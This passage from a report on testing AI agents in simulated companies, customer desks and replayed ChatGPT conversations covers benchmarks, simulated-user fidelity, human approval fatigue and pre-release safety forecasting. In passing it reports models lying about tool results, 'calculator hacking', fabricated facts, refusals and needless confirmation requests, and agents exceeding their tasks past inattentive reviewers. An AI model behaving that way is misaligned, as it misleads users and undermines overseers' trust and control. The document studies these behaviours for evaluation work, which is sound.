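Simulating a full month takes a lot of resources, and less extensive tests can support some claims. Bilal and colleagues rank tests of network and IT agents in five levels, each supporting a stronger claim than the one below.

1. *Static questions.* The model answers fixed questions about logs, incidents or procedures. A high score shows that it can produce plausible text about the work. At the refund desk, this is the set of written cases.
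2. *Replayed tool calls.* The agent chooses which tools to call, and the test setup returns prepared responses. Testers can now claim something about how it investigates: whether it looks in the right places, wastes calls, or stops when it has enough evidence.
3. *Sandbox execution.* The agent's changes take effect in a simulator or other isolated copy. This tests whether a plan that looked safe on paper survives contact with policies and dependencies. The split payment would first show up here.
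4. *A live testbed.* The agent works on a running system that nobody depends on, where responses change over time and tools fail. Testers can inject a fault and see whether the agent contains it or makes it worse.
5. *Canary and rollback.* The agent makes a change to a small part of the operation, called a canary, before wider release. Testers specify who approves it, which measurement would signal trouble, and how quickly the agent must undo the change. A good result supports a claim that it can act within set limits and recover from mistakes.

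The rungs are hard to separate in practice, and the retailer's simulated month would combine features of the sandbox and the live testbed. The ladder is mainly useful for stopping people from claiming too much. In the literature that Bilal and colleagues reviewed, the evidence was fairly strong for agents that read records and diagnose faults, and much less complete for agents that change things. A supplier who cites a high score on written refund cases to justify a $200 payout limit is likewise using evidence from the bottom of the ladder to support a claim at the top.

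The ladder also assumes that an agent can undo its actions, which is more realistic for a network setting than for a refund. An engineer can restore yesterday's configuration in a minute, but the retailer would have to ask the customer to return the money. Bilal and colleagues recommend separating actions that have a well-tested method of reversal from those that don't. Most payments, even small ones, would then belong with the risky actions.

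ITBench, one of the benchmarks in the survey, has 94 scenarios in service reliability, security compliance and cost management. Early agents succeeded in 13.8% of the reliability scenarios and 25.2% of the compliance ones. These results are weak evidence about current models, but they showed that agents could look capable in demonstrations and still fail at whole workflows.

### CEO-Bench

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton, is the most elaborate public example of a simulation with delayed consequences and hidden information. It puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional software company, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. Each week the agent acts through 34 tools, which cover prices, advertising, research, server capacity and negotiations with large clients, and it can query a database of 19 tables. The score is the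 company's cash at the end of the run. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy.

The market contains 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a budget and a standard of quality that rises with the price. A customer subscribes when the price is within their budget and the perceived quality meets their standard. The agent never sees customers' budgets, standards or satisfaction, and has to infer them from cancellations, support tickets and simulated social media posts. Spending on research reduces cash now and may improve the product weeks later. Competitors raise expectations, tastes drift and the economy goes through cycles.

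Almost all of the simulator runs on explicit rules. Chen and colleagues avoided using language models to decide what happens because, in Vending-Bench, a supplier played by a language model could reward an agent for promises the agent couldn't keep. They also gave each part of the simulator its own stream of random numbers, so with the same seed, an agent that pays for market research discovers the same new customer groups in the same order, regardless of its advertising decisions.

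They ran 16 models three times each. The table gives a selection.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 | 500 |
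| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 | 36 |
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – | 500 |

Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with. A simple program with no language model beat all 16. It kept prices fixed, concentrated its advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusted server capacity to recent use.

The comparison favours the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it and reported the best. The program's result shows that a simple winning strategy existed and that no model found one as good, but a human manager starting on day one might not have found it either.

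The variation between runs is at least as informative as the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with its best run, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. All the runs used the same random seed, so much of the difference must come from the model's own choices and their consequences. Three models, including Qwen 3.7 Max, never went bankrupt, but all three ended with less than 40% of their starting money. An owner who could not survive a bankruptcy would judge these results differently from an investor with a hundred such companies, which is another reason to establish what decision the results will inform before choosing the score.

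The cash score also gives no credit for a company that could keep operating after the simulation ends on day 500. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's best run lost all of its customers midway, while Claude Fable 5 still had a business in the final week. A builder could fix this by including the value of remaining subscriptions in the score, or by not telling the agent when the test will end.

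Results also depended on the test setup. The standard setup cleared the agent's history every simulated week and kept only a memory file that the agent could edit. When Chen and colleagues instead ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, their developers' own coding tools, both models took fewer turns per day and did worse. In the first results, from June 2026, one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue. Chen and colleagues noted that Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place in the other two. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table and may well do better.

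Even a simulator this detailed reduces the product to a single number for quality and omits legal compliance, security and fundraising. An agent that makes money in it has shown that it can manage prices and spending under uncertainty, but the simulator does not test whether the agent would mislead a regulator.

### RehearsalBench

Companies often want to know what would happen if they changed one part of the business, which is a narrower question than whether an agent could run all of it. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and have an AI voice bot do the work. The staff union then reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed the decision in August. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) uses this case to introduce a test of whether language models can forecast the effects of such changes.

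One simulator of a bank's contact centre was built from old call records. It used one bank's records for January to June 1999 to estimate how often calls arrive, how long staff spend on them, how long callers are willing to wait and how often people ring again. Given the recorded arrivals and staff numbers for the next six months, the simulator reproduced the overall outcomes. It did so again with a different bank's records for 2001 to 2003. The simulator then generated 14 fictional banks, each with its own costs, managers' demands and operational problem.

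A model acting as manager can use eight kinds of intervention: staffing, opening hours, call routing, callbacks, an AI voice agent, AI assistance for staff, self-service and coaching. The simulator replays the same calls under each plan and with no change, and measures a plan's effect as the average difference from no change. In the notation above, e(t) stays fixed while the organisation's rules change. A plan that breaches the bank's minimum service requirement receives no credit, however much it saves, which is a simple way to prevent a good total from obscuring the breach.

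In one run, the finance team at a simulated bank wanted payroll cut by 10%. GPT-6 Astra found in the reports that 15,957 weekday calls between 9 p.m. and midnight had reached a recorded announcement because nobody was on duty. It moved existing staff hours to the evenings and the morning peaks, and declined to promise the cut. Over 13 weeks, the plan was worth $156,683 more than making no change. The model forecast that 11.0% of callers would hang up, and 10.6% did in the simulation.

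Ten models made two attempts at each bank. Seven of the nine that completed enough runs to be ranked chose plans worth 5–7% of the cost of making no change. In a second phase, every model forecast the effects of the same list of interventions, so that Siddiqui and Perera could compare forecasts even where plans differed. On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, including some that are easy to miss. For instance, coaching made more callers hang up because it took staff off the phones.

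The models were much worse at predicting the size of effects. All of them expected a voice agent to increase repeat contacts by about half a percentage point, but the simulated increase was 0.10 percentage points. They expected callbacks to shorten waits by between 1.1 and 5.4 seconds, but the simulated reduction was 0.2 seconds. No model explicitly recommended making no changes, even at two banks where no available plan reliably did better than that.

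The fivefold error is measured against the simulator's figure of 0.10. The old records contain no AI voice agents, so that figure rests on assumptions about what such an agent does, some from published surveys and some the researchers' own. The models' estimates may therefore have been closer than the simulator's to the truth about real call centres. The models had also read sales material that exaggerated the technology's benefits, though that explains an overestimated benefit better than an overestimated cost. Siddiqui and Perera haven't yet rerun the test without that material.

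As a check on the simulation's ranking, twelve models forecast the effects of 33 real organisational changes with the names and dates disguised. The order of the models closely matched their order in the simulation, with a correlation of 0.92 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92), where 1 means identical rankings. This is unusually direct evidence for a simulated organisation, and it is encouraging that two-thirds of the changes had nothing to do with contact centres.

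There are also reasons for caution. The result depends most on two changes at a bank whose records were also used to validate the simulator, and without them the correlation drops to 0.73. The researchers chose the final set of 33 after seeing the benchmark results. Part of the agreement may come from how well the models judge their own uncertainty, since both scores reward a forecast range of sensible width. Siddiqui works at Afterflow, which keeps the simulator private, so outsiders can't yet look for other explanations. Most importantly, the agreement is about which model forecasts best and doesn't show that a bank would gain 5% by following a model's plan.

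### Automating the construction

Building a simulated organisation by hand is slow. Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecOps* that TheAgentCompany took more than 3,000 hours of design work. They tried to have language models do the whole job. Their system starts from a product's features, such as replying to an email, and splits the work into four phases.

One model writes a test, and another checks it for flaws. In one example, the test told an email assistant to reply to David with the third-quarter projections, and the reviewing model flagged that no projections existed. A third model then sets up the environment, in this case by sending David's email and making up the figures. A model runs the test by operating the product with keyboard and mouse, as a person would, while the system captures the screen. Finally, one model inspects what changed in the mailbox, and another decides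 whether the product has a bug. In this example the product had one, because the assistant had signed its reply with the placeholder "[your name]".

Ahmed and colleagues ran 99 tests on five products that handle email, files or personnel questions. Their system found 164 real bugs, raised 15 false alarms and missed 26 bugs that human reviewers saw in the same runs. It therefore caught 86% of the bugs that appeared, a figure that excludes any bug the tests never triggered. Each test cost about $0.73 and took less than eight minutes.

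These tests leave out most of what makes an organisation difficult. Each covers one feature in one short task, with no colleagues to consult and no approval limit. The products ran on a real mail service, so the system could add emails to the inbox but couldn't backdate them or control the clock. It could not have staged a warehouse record that arrives three days late. A language model also writes the tests and judges the results, so a mistaken standard for a good refund could go unnoticed in every phase. *Era by Eon* avoids that problem by using code to compute the right answers, but this works only for questions whose answers code can compute.

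The two kinds of construction suit different jobs for the retailer. It could run a hundred automatic tests every time the supplier changes the model, for about the cost of one wrongly refunded television. Testing the payout limit requires late records, absent supervisors and split payments, which people who know the refund desk will have to build in themselves.

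## Simulated customers and colleagues

Hiring people to play the customers who make 10,000 requests in the retailer's simulated month would be slow and expensive, so testers usually instruct a language model to play each customer. A model used this way is called a simulated user. The agent's score then depends partly on how well this second model plays a customer, and researchers have begun to check simulated users against real people.

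### Writing the part

The tester's instructions to the model have four parts. The persona describes who the customer is and how they write, such as a retired teacher who sends short messages and hates being asked anything twice. The goal, such as getting a refund for a broken toaster, is never shown to the agent. The known facts include the customer's name and what they paid, and the tester must also decide what the customer doesn't know, such as the order number. The stopping rule sets when the model ends the conversation.

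*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used customer-service test with a simulated customer. The agent works for an airline or an online shop and has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. The simulated customer reveals its request gradually and sends a stop marker once it has achieved its goal. A program then passes the run only if the final database matches the correct one and the agent told the customer everything the task required. *τ-bench* also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts.

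The simulated customer can make mistakes too. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. It made errors in 40% of the retail conversations and 47% of the airline ones. Most were harmless, but 12% of the retail conversations and 13% of the airline ones contained a critical error, meaning one that made the task impossible. In a new set of telephone-support tasks, the researchers gave the customer a simulated phone. If the agent asked whether airplane mode was on, the customer checked the phone instead of making up an answer. The error rate fell to 16%, and the critical error rate to 6%. The retailer could similarly give its simulated customers an inbox of order confirmations.

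The retailer needs simulated customers that follow their script and also behave like its real customers. In *VitaBench* (2025), two annotators gave a simulated user an average of 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to its instructions, inventing nothing and staying relevant. A model could get that score while behaving unlike any of the retailer's real customers.

### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference between simulated and real customers by replacing τ-bench's simulated customer with people. The Carnegie Mellon team recruited 451 US adults online to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people for each task. They then had 31 language models play the same parts, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

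In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. Asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three. The averages show a similar contrast:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
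|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It scored lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

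Models also rated the service higher than the participants did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher, on a scale spanning two points. Its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower.

The human ratings also conflicted with τ-bench's automated scores. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer can't see that a refund went to the wrong card, and the answer key can contain errors. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

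The participants were also playing a role, and the researchers used a model to discard conversations in which participants played it badly. This filter may have removed some of the careless behaviour that real customers show. The simulators tested are no longer the newest models, but Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

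A smaller study found that simulated customers do not always make an agent look better. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, then calculated the average error:

error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

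Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. On tasks where the agent never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. With equal weights, the error over those two levels is (30.8 + 21.0)/2 = 25.9 percentage points. Over all six levels, the error was 15.1 points.

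Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers set each task's level from only five simulated runs, so a task could land in the 0% group through bad luck and do better on the next attempt with any user, simulated or human.

The comparison between groups of people is harder to explain away. Because the study used three tasks at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%, the simulated average was 50% by design. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 participants. A retailer that checked its simulator only against speakers of Standard American English would find that the averages almost matched, and would miss the 11-point shortfall for speakers of African American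 Vernacular English. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

### Deciding like a customer

People who play customers in a study can be as curt as real customers, but they have no faulty product and no money at stake, so they have no reason to decide that a refund isn't worth another message. Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore distinguishes whether a simulated user sounds like a real one (communicative fidelity) from whether it makes similar decisions (decision fidelity).

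Chen had 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment. At up to three points in each sampled conversation, Chen gave a language model the parent's profile and everything written so far, and asked for the parent's next message. A second model then placed the real and simulated messages on the same scale:

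- 0: resisting
- 1: exploring
- 2: engaging
- 3: considering
- 4: deciding

The bias is the simulated message's position minus the real one's. In 374 conversations, it averaged +0.09 for parents who eventually paid and +0.40 for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, resisting fell from 25.1% of real messages to 13.5% of simulated ones, while considering rose from 21.9% to 40.1%. Where a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated one asked the price. Considering also rose among buyers, from 33.7% to 46.6%, even though their average bias was small.

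The difference widened after a sales pitch, when real customers were considering the purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%. An agent trained against these simulated customers would learn to pitch more. The refund desk would run the same risk if its agent offered store credit instead of cash. Simulated customers might politely consider the offer, while real ones might stop replying and dispute the charge with their bank.

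Chen also tried to correct the bias by telling the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. This lowered the average bias over all customers from +0.24 to −0.04, so the simulator looked realistic overall. But it made simulated buyers and non-buyers alike more reluctant. The bias was +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, and the gap between the two groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested but not which customers should be uninterested.

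Part of that remaining gap is probably unavoidable. A real parent knows whether they can afford the service, while the model has only a profile and a conversation. Even an ideal simulator with only that information would simulate a willingness to buy somewhere between the two groups, too high for non-buyers and too low for buyers. The original upward bias and the reaction to sales pitches are better evidence of a fault in the models. A tester can supply the missing knowledge by making willingness one of the customer's private facts, for example by telling the model that this customer will give up after two requests for a photograph.

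The results come from one service, which has its own customs about refusing politely. A model assigned the positions on the scale, although a model from another company produced the same pattern. Chen also compared only messages that customers sent, so the method cannot show how often a simulated customer would reply when a real one would have said nothing.

### One broken toaster, two customers

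Suppose a customer bought two toasters from the retailer, one for $40 in April and one for $85 in June. The June toaster arrived broken last week. The policy allows refunds for 30 days, so the agent should refund $85.

A cooperative simulated customer opens with its name, the June order number and a description of the damage, and the agent finds the order and issues the refund. A human customer writes that the toaster is broken and, when the agent asks for an order number, copies the one from the April email instead of the June one. The agent finds that the 30-day refund period has passed and refuses, and the customer types "ok" and leaves without correcting the number.

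| | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $85 | Nothing |
| Final database | Correct | Wrong |
| Policy applied to the order given | Correctly | Correctly |
| Customer's rating | 5 out of 5 | No answer |
| What the tester learns | The agent can pay a valid claim | The agent doesn't check for a second order |

In the second failure, the customer copied the wrong number, but an agent that looked for other recent toasters on the account would have caught the mistake. Real customers will keep making this mistake, even if a tester might blame them for the failure. Seshadri and colleagues also attributed some failures to users when they sorted 45 failed conversations with people and 45 in simulation by cause. They held the user responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation.

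Simulated customers can also lead the retailer to choose the wrong agent. Suppose agent A succeeds with 97% of clear requests and 50% of mistaken ones, while agent B manages 93% and 80%. If every simulated customer is clear, A scores higher in the simulation. But if 30% of real customers are mistaken, A succeeds with 82.9% of requests and B with 89.1%, a difference of 620 customers a month.

### Colleagues and supervisors

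The agent also depends on clerks and supervisors, who have their own work to do. They are usually simulated in the same way as customers. In TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, each colleague has a name, a role and private instructions on how to respond in certain situations, according to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025). *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) also delays colleagues' replies until later in the simulated week, and its colleagues hold documents that the agent can see only if they share them.

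Simulating conflicting instructions takes more preparation, because two managers can disagree convincingly only if each has a reason. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises TheAgentCompany and a similar project for building only the systems and data their tasks require, without a history of past operations or employees with differing views. Fair grading can also make simulated colleagues' requests unrealistically clear. The software behind *AutoBuddy* (2026) checks that every request from a colleague states what the correct answer depends on, such as which document to update. Without that check the grading might be arbitrary, but a real supervisor may leave such details out.

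Testers can ask a model to play a difficult colleague. One persona in *Drift-Bench* (2026) is a marketing coordinator with 15 years at the company who works around new systems and avoids committing to anything. It is harder to know how often a real person like this would stall, and a model's guess is poor evidence. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) had two language models answer a workplace questionnaire as the same 114 invented employees, and the models chose the same answer to only 34.1% of the questions.

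The evidence about how real people approve an agent's actions is better, at least in programming. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might also have read the requests more carefully if they had been working on their own projects.

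In a randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved 40.3% of the requests that exceeded its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. The requests can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files.

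No one seems to have tested simulated supervisors the way Zhou and colleagues tested simulated customers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and starts approving everything, but it presents its results as modelling, not as a study of people. The fatigue in such a simulation is whatever the builder assumed. A language model that receives each approval request separately will not tire, so it will probably be a much better supervisor than the retailer's real one.

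For approvals, a simple rule may therefore be more useful than a model playing the supervisor. The retailer could program its simulated supervisor to miss a set share of bad requests, increase that share as the queue grows, and test several miss rates. If the agent requests 20 wrong payments in a month, a supervisor who catches 90% lets two through, while one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, lets through about 17. Refund clerks are not programmers and could catch more or fewer, but the retailer would at least learn whether its $200 limit depends on an attentive supervisor.

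### Correcting the simulation

The retailer can use its years of messages from real customers to adjust its simulated ones. It should set some of the messages aside to check the adjusted simulator. *When AI plays the customer*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times by software engineer Spurthi Tallam, proposes three checks before a company relies on simulated results. Simulated customers should write fragments, omit details and give up as often as real ones do. They should react to the agent in similar ways, for instance when it asks for the same thing twice. And when a company compares versions of its agent, the same version should do best in both simulated and real conversations. The retailer's records must include chats that customers abandoned after one message so that it can check how often they give up.

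Adjusting the instructions takes little effort, but the results are unpredictable. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a persona for GPT-5-mini that was intended to be more realistic, and tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

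Training a model on human conversations may work better. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) trained its simulated customer on conversations written by crowdworkers, and in one example the customer moves from promising to think about an offer to asking the seller to stop writing. But crowdworkers aren't considering a real purchase that they could lose interest in. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the four specially trained models also scored lower on the index, between 46.9 and 67.2, than the best general-purpose model, which scored 76.0. Two groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

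Testers can also check whether simulated customers depart from their assigned roles. *SmartSalesBench* (2026) counts how often a simulated buyer starts helping the seller or gives in without a reason, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the τ-bench approach, chose its simulator by comparing candidates' error rates. Both measures detect only departures from the assigned role, so they can't show whether the tester assigned the wrong mix of customers.

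A mixed sample deals with that more directly. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The retailer can use the overlap to correct its estimate:

corrected rate = simulated rate on all cases + (human rate − simulated rate on the shared cases)

Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated cases. In the cases run with both simulated customers and people, it succeeds 91% of the time with simulated customers and 79% with people. The corrected rate is then 90 + (79 − 91) = 78%. With only 100 shared cases, that figure could easily be off by several percentage points. The correction also doesn't fix the weakness of the human sample, in which paid participants persist with claims that real customers would drop.

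The retailer should make the same comparison for each group of customers. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to report results by user, goal and context. The retailer may not know its customers' age or dialect, and guessing these from their messages would raise privacy problems. But it does know which language they wrote in, whether they used a phone and whether they abandoned the claim. Small groups will have few human conversations to compare, and the old records show how customers treated a clerk. Customers may have less patience with an agent, and the retailer can find that out only in a trial with real customers.

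## Replaying recorded use, and whether the model can tell it is a test

A company that already has an AI system in use can test its successor on recorded messages from real customers instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. The method, called deployment simulation, replays the start of an old conversation and has an unreleased model write the next reply.

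OpenAI replays recorded conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Conventional safety tests are poorly suited to this because testers choose difficult prompts. A model that fails 5% of those prompts might misbehave in one ordinary conversation in a thousand or one in a million.

### The five steps

1. *Sample.* Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives them a "prefix", and delete everything after it.
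2. *Regenerate.* The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. *Audit.* An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
4. *Estimate.* The researchers add anything important to their list, fix the grading instructions for every item, and count how often each kind occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
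5. *Check.* After the release, they apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose the retailer plans to replace the model behind its refund agent in March. It could take 5,000 conversations from February, cut each off at a random customer message, and have the new model answer. If 10 of the new model's replies promise a refund that the policy forbids, the forecast rate of forbidden promises is 0.2%. In April the retailer can count the forbidden promises in March's real replies and compare the actual rate with the forecast. The fifth step therefore directly measures predictive validity. Most of the simulated companies described earlier have no such measurement.

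Williams and colleagues measure the distance between a forecast rate r₁ and the real rate r₂ with the symmetric multiplicative error:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

The error is the forecast rate divided by the real rate, or the reverse, whichever is larger. A perfect forecast therefore scores 1, and a forecast that is half or double the real rate scores 2. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000 and the rate later found was 39.0, so the error is 39.0/25.1 = 1.55. A count of zero would make one ratio infinite, so the calculation first adds half a case to every count and one to every sample size.

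### Results for the GPT-5 series

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying details automatically. They left out business customers, developers and any conversation with an attached file.

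The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, from harassment and sexual content to lying about the results of a tool. A language model graded the last reply in each conversation. They compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each behaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model.

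Replay was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7. Replay was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

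The figure of 7 out of 13 slightly understates how well the challenging prompts did. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts. The score therefore stayed at zero across every release and predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 and replay in 9 of 10. Still, prompts that every model passes cannot forecast changes, and the real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

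Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives GPT-5.4's rates for six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns compare the error of replay with the error of assuming no change.

| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
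| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

Replay successfully forecast that lies about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's rate. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled, so the forecast was about 21 times too low.

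Over all 20 behaviours, replay was no better than assuming no change. It did better on 11 of them, but its average was slightly worse on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which scores a forecast by how improbable it makes the observed counts. The p-value was 0.6567, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two-thirds of the time.

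Williams and colleagues note that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the previous rate hard to beat as a prediction. Among the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay had a smaller error than the previous rate for eight. Looking only at those behaviours favours replay, because nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change, and assuming no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on all 11. A company that wants one number for each behaviour would have done about as well with last month's figures. Replay is more useful as a warning that a particular rate is about to change, and its warning about tools would have helped.

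Replay did better against challenging prompts, with a smaller error for six of nine kinds of content and a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, and they explain why. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards they found two mistakes that had both favoured replay. They had miscalculated the estimates from the challenging prompts, and had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes raised the p-value against challenging prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and against assuming no change from 0.20 to 0.66.

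The typical forecast across the releases was closer than these comparisons may suggest. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7. According to the same summary, occasional errors about ten times larger make it hard to trust a forecast of a sudden increase, which might be an artefact of the simulation.

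The audit in step 3 has had only one real test, because the researchers know of only one new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during those months. This was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when they went back and simulated that release. Calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find something rarer.

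### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because users start having different conversations, or because the simulation differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations. This ruled out the first cause, so any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulation itself or from chance.

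Suppose the retailer's new model makes forbidden promises in 0.2% of replies when it replays February's conversations and in 0.3% when it replays March's, while the real rate in March is 0.6%. Using the February replay to forecast March then gives a rate that is too low by a factor of 3. The change in customers' messages accounts for a factor of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and the unrealistic simulation for a factor of 0.6/0.3 = 2. If the real rate in March had been 0.2%, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have been right by luck.

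For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since corrected, between the software they used to generate replies and the live product's. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its customers will do.

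The problem remained after the repair. For its GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and found that the simulation alone produced a median error of 1.5. Chance could not explain some of the errors. OpenAI also reported that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them, so it skipped the fifth step for that release. A retailer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old simulation until the live results are in.

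The age of the conversations also matters. Rates of misbehaviour changed from week to week while the same model was in service, typically by more than they differed between one release and the next. Changes in how people used the models could have caused this, but so could the changes OpenAI was making to the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get variety, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. For the refund desk, a January forecast based on October conversations would miss the customers returning Christmas presents.

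### Simulated tools for coding agents

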